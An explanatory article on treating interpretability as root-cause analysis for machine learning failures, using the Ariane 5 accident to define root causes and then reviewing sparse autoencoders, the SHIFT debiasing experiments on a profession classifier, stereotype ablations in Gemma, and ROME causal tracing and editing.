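# Interpretability as root-cause analysis for machine learning failures

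## What a root cause is in engineering and in a trained network

Root cause analysis is the systematic search for the conditions behind a failure, so that they can be corrected and the failure does not happen again. It is routine in spaceflight, nuclear power and manufacturing. Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside trained machine learning models, such as the neural networks that run chatbots and sort images. When a model misbehaves, developers usually train it further until the misbehaviour stops appearing in tests. They can do this without learning what inside the model caused it. Some researchers instead use interpretability to find the internal cause first, and then correct it.

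Whether their findings count as root causes depends on what the term means. Engineers have used it long enough to give it some definite meaning, and one well-documented accident illustrates the distinctions they draw.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The agency and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an independent inquiry board. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996) sets out the board's findings, starting from the rocket's destruction and working back in time.

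The rocket broke up because it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. It had turned that far because the main computer had commanded its nozzles to swing to their limit. The computer had calculated that command from a diagnostic pattern instead of flight data. The active guidance unit, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, had put out the pattern after a software error shut down its processor. The error occurred when the unit's program tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, and the number was above that format's maximum of 32,767. A back-up unit with identical hardware and software had stopped for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier.

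The explosion is the symptom that observers saw. A proximate cause is the last link in the causal chain before the failure. If the failure is the loss of guidance, the proximate cause is the overflow in the conversion and the shutdown it triggered. An engineer who stopped there would protect only that conversion against oversized numbers.

Several earlier decisions led to the overflow. The guidance software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. The part that failed aligned the guidance platform before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold. Launch crews used that feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The software's designers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left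 three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they believed those three could not grow large enough to overflow. The variable that did overflow depends on horizontal velocity. It stayed within range on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster.

Nobody checked whether the old assumption held for the new rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit on that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight could also have caught the error, but they used software in place of the real guidance units. Lions and colleagues conclude that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

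The reuse of software without fresh verification is therefore the best candidate for a root cause, although the board never used that term. It called the overflow and the missing protection the "primary technical causes" and named the review process as a contributory factor. The repairs listed in ESA's announcement of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), show the practical difference between addressing the technical causes and addressing the root cause. Switching off the alignment function after lift-off and keeping the processor running after a fault deal with this particular failure. ESA also promised to re-examine all the software embedded in the rocket's equipment, to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible, and to run real trajectories on the guidance electronics. Those measures could catch untested assumptions in other units.

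### What the engineering guides prescribe

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear sites, defined root causes in a standard on investigating abnormal events as the fundamental causes that explain why the direct causes existed and whose correction prevents recurrence (DOE, 1993). Other guides call a direct cause the proximate or immediate cause. NASA's accident-investigation rules, since replaced, defined a contributing factor as something that may have helped to bring the event about but whose removal would not, by itself, have prevented it (NASA, 2006).

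These definitions don't specify how far back an investigator should go. One can ask why the Ariane partners left out the trajectory data, and then why they worked under the conditions that led them to do so. *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a root cause as a causal factor with "no predecessor that is relevant for the purpose of the analysis". It also calls for a stopping rule, a reasoned statement of when to stop looking. A typical rule is to stop at the last point where somebody could take corrective action, before reaching factors that nobody can influence, such as the weather. So the choice of root cause depends partly on who is asking and what they can change. IEC also notes that an event normally has more than one root cause.

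The standard divides an investigation into five steps. First, investigators decide whether an analysis is needed and set its scope. Second, they establish what happened, where, when and who was involved, which is usually the largest part of the work. Third, they analyse how and why it happened. Fourth, they validate the result by distinguishing the possible explanations and deciding between them. Fifth, they present their conclusions, often with recommended actions. The process is iterative because analysis exposes gaps that require more data.

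For validation, the standard's British edition, IEC's *BS EN 62740:2015* (2015), suggests experiments that repeat the event where possible, and says that any simulation must be representative. If the aim is a factual account, only one conclusion should remain. People who may have had a part in causing the event should give evidence but stay off the team. Reviewers should ask whether a corrective action brings new risks before anyone carries it out, and afterwards someone should watch for the same or a similar event.

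DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024) describes change analysis, a technique that matters a good deal for machine learning. The analyst compares the failed case with a similar case that didn't have the problem, lists every difference, and asks which of them had an effect. This can help explain, for example, why a system that worked 99 times failed on the hundredth. DOE considers the popular "five whys" method, in which the analyst repeatedly asks "why?", useful for finding apparent causes but does not prefer it for root causes. These are all prescriptions, which analysts may not follow in practice.

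### Five checks

The five checks below, used to assess each case, are this reference's own selection from the steps above, worded to also fit a trained model. No standard lists them as a set.

*Reproduction* means that investigators can produce the failure at will. After the Ariane accident, engineers ran the guidance software on a ground computer with the trajectory data from the flight, and the same chain of events followed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so reproducing one of their failures tends to mean getting a stable failure rate over many runs.

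*Alternatives* means that investigators have ruled out rival explanations, especially simpler ones. The Ariane board ruled out the weather and an oscillation in the hydraulic pressure of the main engine's nozzle controls, which had begun 22 seconds into the sequence. The board considered the oscillation significant and not fully explained, but found that it did not contribute to the loss. For a model, the rival explanations are often mundane, such as an ambiguous prompt or a mistake in the script that scores the answers.

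The *causal test* has three parts. Removing the suspected cause removes the failure, restoring it brings the failure back, and a control change of similar size does neither. The removal part resembles a technique in IEC's catalogue that builds its whole diagram from a counterfactual test of whether the event would have happened without a given factor. The restoration and the control come from ordinary experimental method. Accident investigators can often apply the test only in argument or simulation, because the machine is gone. Lions and colleagues report a simulation that reproduced the failure but describe no companion run in which the conversion was protected and the guidance units kept working. Their case rests on the code, the memory contents of the recovered units and the match with the simulation, and it is hard to doubt, but a model can be tested more directly than a lost rocket.

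*Origin* means that investigators have traced the cause to whatever created it. For Ariane, this was decisions about reuse, specification and testing. For a model, it may be a group of training examples, a decision by the developer, or the reward, the score that some kinds of training push a model to increase. Without this check, even a well-supported diagnosis reaches only the proximate cause.

A fix passes the *recurrence* test if the failure does not return in new situations and nothing else breaks. NASA required a plan that matched corrective actions to every finding, and had its safety offices monitor whether the responsible organisations carried them out. This is good practice, but a completed action may still not work, so IEC asks for continued monitoring of the event itself.

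### Why a network has no faulty line

The Ariane investigators traced the fault to one conversion instruction, which lacked the protection that comparable instructions in the same part of the code had. A neural network has no such instruction to point to. It turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds the results together and applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A large model has billions of weights, which stay fixed once training is over. The numbers that the network computes from a particular input are called its activations, and they change with every input.

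No programmer chose the weights. Training starts from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them in whatever direction improves the output on the current examples. Each weight ends up contributing to many behaviours, and each behaviour depends on many weights. No comments or justification documents explain them. When a model gives a harmful answer, nothing has malfunctioned, because the multiplications are all correct. Lions and colleagues made a similar point about conventional code, which "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system" because it expresses a design. The nearest thing to a faulty specification for a network is in the data and the reward, outside the network itself.

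Evidence is much easier to collect from a network than from a rocket failure. Ariane's debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna, and some of the decisive evidence came from the memory of a guidance unit that searchers recovered. Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every activation and repeat the run as often as they like, but they lack a way to interpret the numbers they record.

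A single activation is hard to interpret because it may rise for several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. For example, if a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4, and a direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the amount of that direction present is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A direction that appears to stand for one concept, such as legal language or a request for medical help, is called a feature, or a latent in some papers.

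A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary, which may hold tens of thousands of entries or more. In a standard version it takes a list of activations x and computes feature strengths f, then rebuilds the list from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

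ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and W, b and c are further settings that the SAE learns. Training makes the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second penalty just by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match.

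This procedure doesn't name the features, so a person or another model reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and proposes a label, which can be wrong or too narrow. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the dictionary leaves out part of what the model computes. If the cause of a failure is in that part, a search through the features will miss it.

### Measuring what a component does

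A feature that is active during a failure may be a bystander. To find out, researchers change it and watch the output.

Ablation sets a feature or component to zero, or to its average value over many inputs. Zero may be a value that a component never takes in normal use. Later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Using the average usually causes less disruption.

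Activation patching is a form of change analysis in which the researcher can swap the differences between two runs one at a time. For example, one run may use a prompt that triggers the failure and the other a near-identical prompt that does not. The researcher copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other. If the value from the good run removes the failure and the value from the bad run causes it, that place in the network carries a difference that matters to the failure.

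Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction in the activations while the model runs. It can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the direction produced it on the original occasion, because strong enough steering may create behaviour that originally had a different cause. Similarly, showing that a match can set a house on fire doesn't rule out an electrical fault as the cause of an earlier fire.

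To compare components, researchers need a number. They choose a metric m that captures the failure, such as the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The indirect effect (IE) of a component is the metric under the intervention minus the metric without it:

IE = m(with intervention) − m(without intervention)

The word "indirect" comes from mediation analysis, where an indirect effect is the influence an input has on an outcome through an intermediate variable. A negative value means the intervention lowered the metric.

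Exact measurement needs a new run for every component. With a dictionary of 50,000 features that means 50,000 runs for a single input. Attribution is the shortcut. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly, and assumes that this rate holds all the way:

IE ≈ gradient × (new activation − old activation)

One ordinary run and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, give the gradients for all the features at once.

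Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, the metric's gradient with respect to that feature is 2, and a researcher wants to know the effect of setting it to zero. The approximation gives a change in the metric of 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. When the researcher reruns the model with the feature set to zero, the metric falls by only 4.

The two differ because the gradient is the slope at one point, and the slope can change as the activation falls. For example, a later part of the network might respond only when the activation exceeds 1, with the metric rising by 2 for each unit above that threshold. Lowering the activation from 3 to 1 then lowers the metric by 4, and lowering it from 1 to zero changes nothing further. The gradient at 3 does not reflect this flat stretch. Averaging the slope over the whole path corrects the estimate in this example. The slope is 2 for two-thirds of the path and zero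 for the rest, so the average is 4/3, and 4/3 × (−3) = −4. Averaging requires several gradient calculations instead of one.

An overestimate like this does little harm if the researcher then reruns the model to check the top-ranked features. An underestimate is worse because the feature never makes the list to be checked. For example, if a feature's activation is 3 but the later part of the network levels off above 1, the slope at 3 is zero. Attribution then gives the feature no importance, although ablating it might change the metric a great deal.

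### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose that ablating a feature cuts a model's errors on some test from 100 to 60. The feature is very probably related to the errors, but the result has several possible explanations. The other 60 errors may have different causes. The feature may be a contributing factor in NASA's sense, one of several that add up. Or the ablation may have shifted the output in a direction that reduces errors without affecting their cause. For example, a model that answers "yes" too often will give fewer wrong "yes" answers after almost any change that favours "no". To check for this, it helps to ablate unrelated features of similar strength as a control, and to count how many correct answers the original ablation made wrong.

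Even a fall from 100 errors to zero would not show that a fix had reached the root cause, because a failure with several necessary links stops when any one of them is removed. If Ariane's back-up guidance unit had run different software and survived, the main computer would have switched to it, as designed, and the rocket could have flown on. Repairing the back-up could therefore have prevented the loss, but no one would call the back-up the root cause. Similarly, blocking a feature deep in a network can stop an error even when the feature only passes on a result from earlier layers, where the error originates.

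Redundancy can lead to the opposite error. If two features are each sufficient to produce a wrong answer, ablating only one leaves the answer wrong, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither is a cause.

Intervening on a finished network cannot by itself show where a feature came from. Training produced the feature, but an ablation experiment does not identify which examples or which reward were responsible. If developers block the feature in one model and then train the next model on the same data with the same reward, the feature may well reappear.

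## A profession classifier that relied on gender

Researchers who deliberately build a failure into a model know its cause, so they can check whether a diagnosis is correct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a failure into a small text classifier and then removed it with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

The classifier predicts whether the subject of a short professional biography is a nurse or a professor. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

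### How the classifier went wrong

The classifier has two parts. Pythia-70M, an open language model with only about 70 million weights, turns each biography into activations. A linear probe then averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the whole text and takes a weighted sum of them to get a single score. A high score means "nurse". Marks and colleagues trained the probe but not the language model.

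In the training data, every nurse is female and every professor is male, so the probe can put weight on both gender and profession. Suppose it computes 2 × (female) + 1 × (nursing), where each quantity is +1 or −1, and predicts "nurse" when the score is positive. A female nurse scores 3 and a male professor scores −3, so the probe labels both correctly. But a male nurse scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the probe labels him a professor. Setting the gender term to zero gives male and female nurses a score of 1, so the probe labels both as nurses.

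The real probe behaved much like this. On the balanced set, it named the right profession for 61.9% of people and the profession that gender alone would predict for 87.4%. Because the four groups are equal in size, these figures imply that it was right about roughly 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%.

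### Finding and removing the shortcut

SHIFT begins by ranking features. Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs on the outputs of each layer's components and on the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before any layer has processed it. They used attribution to estimate how ablating each feature would change the metric −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives the training label y for biography x. The simple gradient estimate was too low in parts of the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points instead. They found 67 features with an effect above their threshold.

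A person then judges whether each feature is relevant to the task. In this experiment, the researchers did this by reading the passages on which each feature was most active and looking at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Many features simply detected gendered pronouns or names, and the researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.

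This step works only if people can understand the features. Raters gave the 30 most influential SAE features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons, which are single activations. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

The third step ablates the rejected features whenever the language model runs. An optional fourth step retrains the probe on the same skewed biographies, with the ablation still in place. The method never needs a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. This is its main attraction, since developers may have no data in which the shortcut and the intended signal predict different labels.

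The version of the paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, adds a test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than 2 billion weights. In that test, the researchers rejected 43 of 46 features. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
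| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features ablated | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

In Pythia, most of the improvement came from the ablation. By the same calculation as before, it raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses by about 60 percentage points and lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses by about 7. Retraining recovered part of that loss.

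In Gemma, the ablation removed the classifier's dependence on gender but also made it worse at recognising professions. It had to be retrained to perform as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on skewed data did not restore the shortcut, though it could have if enough information about gender had survived the ablation. The retrained classifier's answers matched gender 52.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

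Marks and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need an SAE. It measures how similar each biography is to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities alone. On Gemma it reached 90.2%, well above SHIFT before retraining and somewhat below SHIFT after retraining. The developer has to describe the intended task in words but doesn't have to know what the shortcut is.

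### Deleting the gendered words

An online critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task was too easy to show that SAEs are useful. The critic reran the Pythia experiment and ablated only the 10 rejected features that came from the word embeddings. Accuracy reached 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55, and worst-group accuracy reached 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 features gave 84% overall but 58.5% for the worst group. An embedding carries no information about the surrounding sentence, so the 10 features can do little more than recognise particular words, such as "she".

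The critic then dropped the SAEs, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, and trained a new probe on the edited text. With activations from an early layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, marginally better than SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the layer Marks and colleagues had chosen, it reached only 86.5%, so word deletion did not match SHIFT at the same layer. Later layers may still encode gender, inferred from the first names and words like "husband" that the critic left in.

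In a reply, Samuel Marks accepted the main point but distinguished between whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler methods. He said SHIFT did work as intended, because the ablation removed enough information that the probe could not relearn the shortcut. He thought the objection about simpler methods was fair, and that people often underrate such comparisons. He also worried that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it was essentially equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever deletion fails. He considered the results without embedding features "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally.

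Marks pointed out that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to expose a shortcut nobody had suspected. Someone who deletes words has to know which words to delete. For root-cause analysis this is the more important ability, since investigators seldom know the cause when they start. The experiment didn't test it, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. A stronger test would give the same 67 features to judges who knew nothing about the training data and ask them what was wrong with the classifier.

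*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared ablations at different places in Pythia. Without any ablation, the probe classified 59% of professions correctly. Ablating gender features only in the embeddings raised this to 86%, and ablating them only in the layers above raised it to 84%. Ablating them with a single SAE of a newer design, at the layer the probe reads, raised it to 90%, compared with 88% for the original set of SAEs across the whole model.

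Information about gender enters with the words and passes through the layers to the probe. Researchers can block it near the start or end of this path, but neither block shows where the reliance on gender began.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues ran these comparisons because they wanted to use SHIFT to grade SAEs. A better SAE should separate gender from profession more cleanly, so that ablating one does less damage to the other. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

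S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, A_abl its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Marks and colleagues' results before retraining give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 for Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that they could run the test on many SAEs. The model rated how closely each feature related to each concept. They compared its ratings with their own labels for 60 examples, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they adjusted the instructions, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is at most moderate agreement, and the model tended to miss related features. A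 quicker variant skips the judge and picks the features that most affect a second probe, which is trained to predict the shortcut. It gave similar rankings, but it only works if the developer already knows the shortcut and has labels for it.

With the best SAE for each task, accuracy on Pythia rose from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. Gemma-2-2B's probes relied mainly on profession, although the training data was skewed in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test and removed profession features, which raised accuracy at recognizing gender from 64% to 83% with one pair of professions and from 69% to 94% with the other. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best SAE by its accuracy on balanced data, which a developer in the situation SHIFT is meant for would not have.

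Karvonen and colleagues also set a task using Amazon reviews, in which the product category is entangled with whether the review is favourable. Marks suggested that this task might suit a comparison with word deletion. Karvonen and colleagues aimed to rank SAEs, not to compare them with the best other ways of removing a concept.

The paper also introduces a second score, which is high when ablating the features for one class harms the probe for that class but not the probes for other classes. In a sanity check without the language-model judge, an untrained SAE with random weights scored relatively well. A selective effect on a probe is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

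The critic says this work and SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, are among the follow-ups that used more complex data and found promising results, but still considers them fairly artificial. A test more relevant to safety would take a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and separate its preference for correct answers from its preference for flattering ones.

### Stereotypes that nobody planted

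Bias in a deployed language model usually comes from ordinary training data, so researchers don't know in advance what the shortcut is. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for the features behind such bias in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model of the same family. They gave it lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to write a gender, a race or an education level beside each one. They then ablated 100 features in each layer to see whether this would weaken stereotypes, such as assigning a gender to "engineer", while preserving the model's ability to classify names, including by gender.

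They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and a reference:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) is the share in the reference. The reference was an even split for gender and race, and US labour statistics for education. A value of zero means the two match exactly.

Shan and Mueller selected features either by attribution or by correlation. Correlation favours features that tend to be active when a particular group is present, whether or not they influence the answer. They took the features for gender and race from the name tasks, and those for education from the occupation task. The table gives the resulting change in bias.

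| Bias about occupations | Features chosen by attribution | Features chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −6.1% | −4.4% |
| Race | −34.2% | +23.6% |
| Education | +75.5% | −30.7% |

The attribution-based procedure left name recognition almost intact for gender and race. Accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.0% for gender and fell from 94.9% to 92.9% for race. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model's stereotypes are at least partly separate from its ability to recognise groups. For education, the same procedure backfired because the model began to answer "Bachelor" almost regardless of occupation. For example, it gave every teacher a bachelor's degree, although its earlier answers had been spread over several levels.

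Even the 34.2% reduction for race varied by profession. The model's answers moved closer to an even split for engineers and sheriffs but further from it for janitors and carpenters. With the prompt format reversed so that the label came before the word, attribution-based ablations did little to reduce bias. Because their effect depended on this order, the ablations probably did not reach the source of the stereotype.

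The influential features were also quite different from those in the biography classifier. They responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, and seldom to explicit mentions of gender or race. Shan and Mueller interpret them as stand-ins for stereotypes about competence. A person applying SHIFT might well see no connection between these features and gender or race, and so leave the features in place.

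Another possibility is that many of these features matter for producing any answer at all. After attribution-based ablations, perplexity rose by 30% on average. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and here it mostly reflected stray punctuation and broken formatting. The increase was 70.5% for gender stereotypes about occupations, but only 3.4% for the race features taken from the name task. Ablating those race features reduced bias the most and was among the ablations that damaged the text least.

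### The biography classifier against the five checks

The biography classifier's failure is easy to reproduce. A trained probe always gives the same answer to the same biography, and Karvonen and colleagues and the critic each found a similar failure in their own Pythia probes. The failure is less predictable in Gemma-2-2B, where Karvonen and colleagues found that the strength of the shortcut depended on settings such as the number of examples the probe processed before each weight update.

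The classifier's predictions agreed with gender 87.4% of the time, which rules out generally poor performance, perhaps from lack of data, as the main problem. The word-deletion result confirms that gender was responsible. It also shows that a developer who suspected this could have dealt with it without looking inside the model.

In the causal test, removing the gender features removed most of the errors. Restoration is automatic, since switching the ablation off returns the original classifier. As a control, Marks and colleagues ablated an equal number of random features and saw almost no change. But in each of their Pythia SAEs, fewer than half of the features were active at all on a test batch of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If they drew the random features from the whole dictionary, many may already have been at zero. Unrelated features of similar strength would have made a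 fairer control.

The experimenters knew the origin of the classifier's reliance on gender because they had built the skewed dataset, not because SHIFT revealed it. A developer who started from the 55 rejected features would learn that the classifier was using gender but would still have to work out why, although checking the training data for an imbalance would be an obvious next step. The Gemma results suggest that the imbalance was not the whole explanation, since one probe relied strongly on gender and another only weakly after training on similarly skewed data.

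The shortcut did not return when Marks and colleagues retrained the probe on skewed data with the ablation in place. That is a demanding test, but it covers one pair of professions from one dataset. A new probe trained on the same biographies without the ablation would fail in the same way as the original, so SHIFT corrects only a proximate cause. Developers who can find the missing biographies can balance the data instead, which corrects the original cause and gives about the same accuracy.

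## Facts edited at the place where they seemed to be stored

The researchers who built the biography classifier knew why it failed because they had chosen the skewed training data. A language model picks up facts from ordinary text without anyone choosing them individually, and nobody knows in advance which weights hold them. Model editing aims to change one fact or behaviour without general retraining. If a model gives a wrong or outdated fact, a developer could in principle find the weights that hold it and change only those.

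In 2022 researchers introduced a procedure that located where a model seemed to store a fact and then edited the fact there. Later work tested the two steps separately and found that the edits often succeeded, but that their success had little to do with whether they were made at the location the first step had identified.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier words to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word position separately. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position. Both parts add their output to those numbers, and the next layer takes the result as input.

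Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which obscures the subject, so the model will probably answer wrongly. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one saved activation back into its place. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information that matters to the fact. The activation's indirect effect is the resulting gain in the probability of "Seattle".

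Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Unsurprisingly, Meng and colleagues also found strong effects just before the answer. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject at the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

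### Rewriting one matrix

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP contains two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a memory. The activations that represent a subject act as a key, and multiplying the key by W retrieves a value, which represents what the model recalls. Moving the Space Needle to Paris means making its key retrieve a new value:

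Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix. The key k\* is the average activation at the end of "Space Needle" when the name follows various short random texts. The value v\* is a list of numbers that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. The researchers find v\* by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. C describes how the keys of ordinary text vary together and is estimated from Wikipedia. T turns a column of numbers into a row. The method is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

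Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by the difference between the new and old values, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by this fraction:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

A key with no overlap keeps its old value, and the value of a key with a tenth of the overlap changes a tenth as much. Subjects with similar keys can therefore change along with the one the researcher meant to edit.

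Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still favoured the right answer for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
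|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" that both generalised to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician" but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics. The paper describes ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. A successor, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers so that it can edit many facts at once.

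Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and words. Edits worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the match holds for individual facts, as it should if tracing finds where each one is stored. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, five adjacent layers at a time, and then edited it separately at nine different layers. They put both results on comparable scales:

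tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The first formula uses the probability of the true answer. For one Space Needle prompt, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If a restoration raised the noisy probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be about 0.54. The second formula uses the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit.

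At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so a stronger trace went with a slightly less successful edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's rewrite score varied little, however. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. The paraphrase score varied more, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variance explained by the choice of layer.

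Inserting a new fact may be the wrong task for this comparison, since it doesn't require removing the old one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of variance in rewrite scores explained by layer alone and by layer and tracing together, for ROME and for fine-tuning across five layers. The example prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

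| Task | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer ("Sweden") | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Erase the true answer ("Spain") | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
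| Force the true answer despite a noised subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The last task copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even on that task, tracing added at most 3.2 points. The erasure result matters more for diagnosis, because one would expect removing a fact to depend on where the fact is stored.

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, a second model and a different localisation method. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. This answers the objection that a fact spread across the whole network is partly present wherever one edits. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

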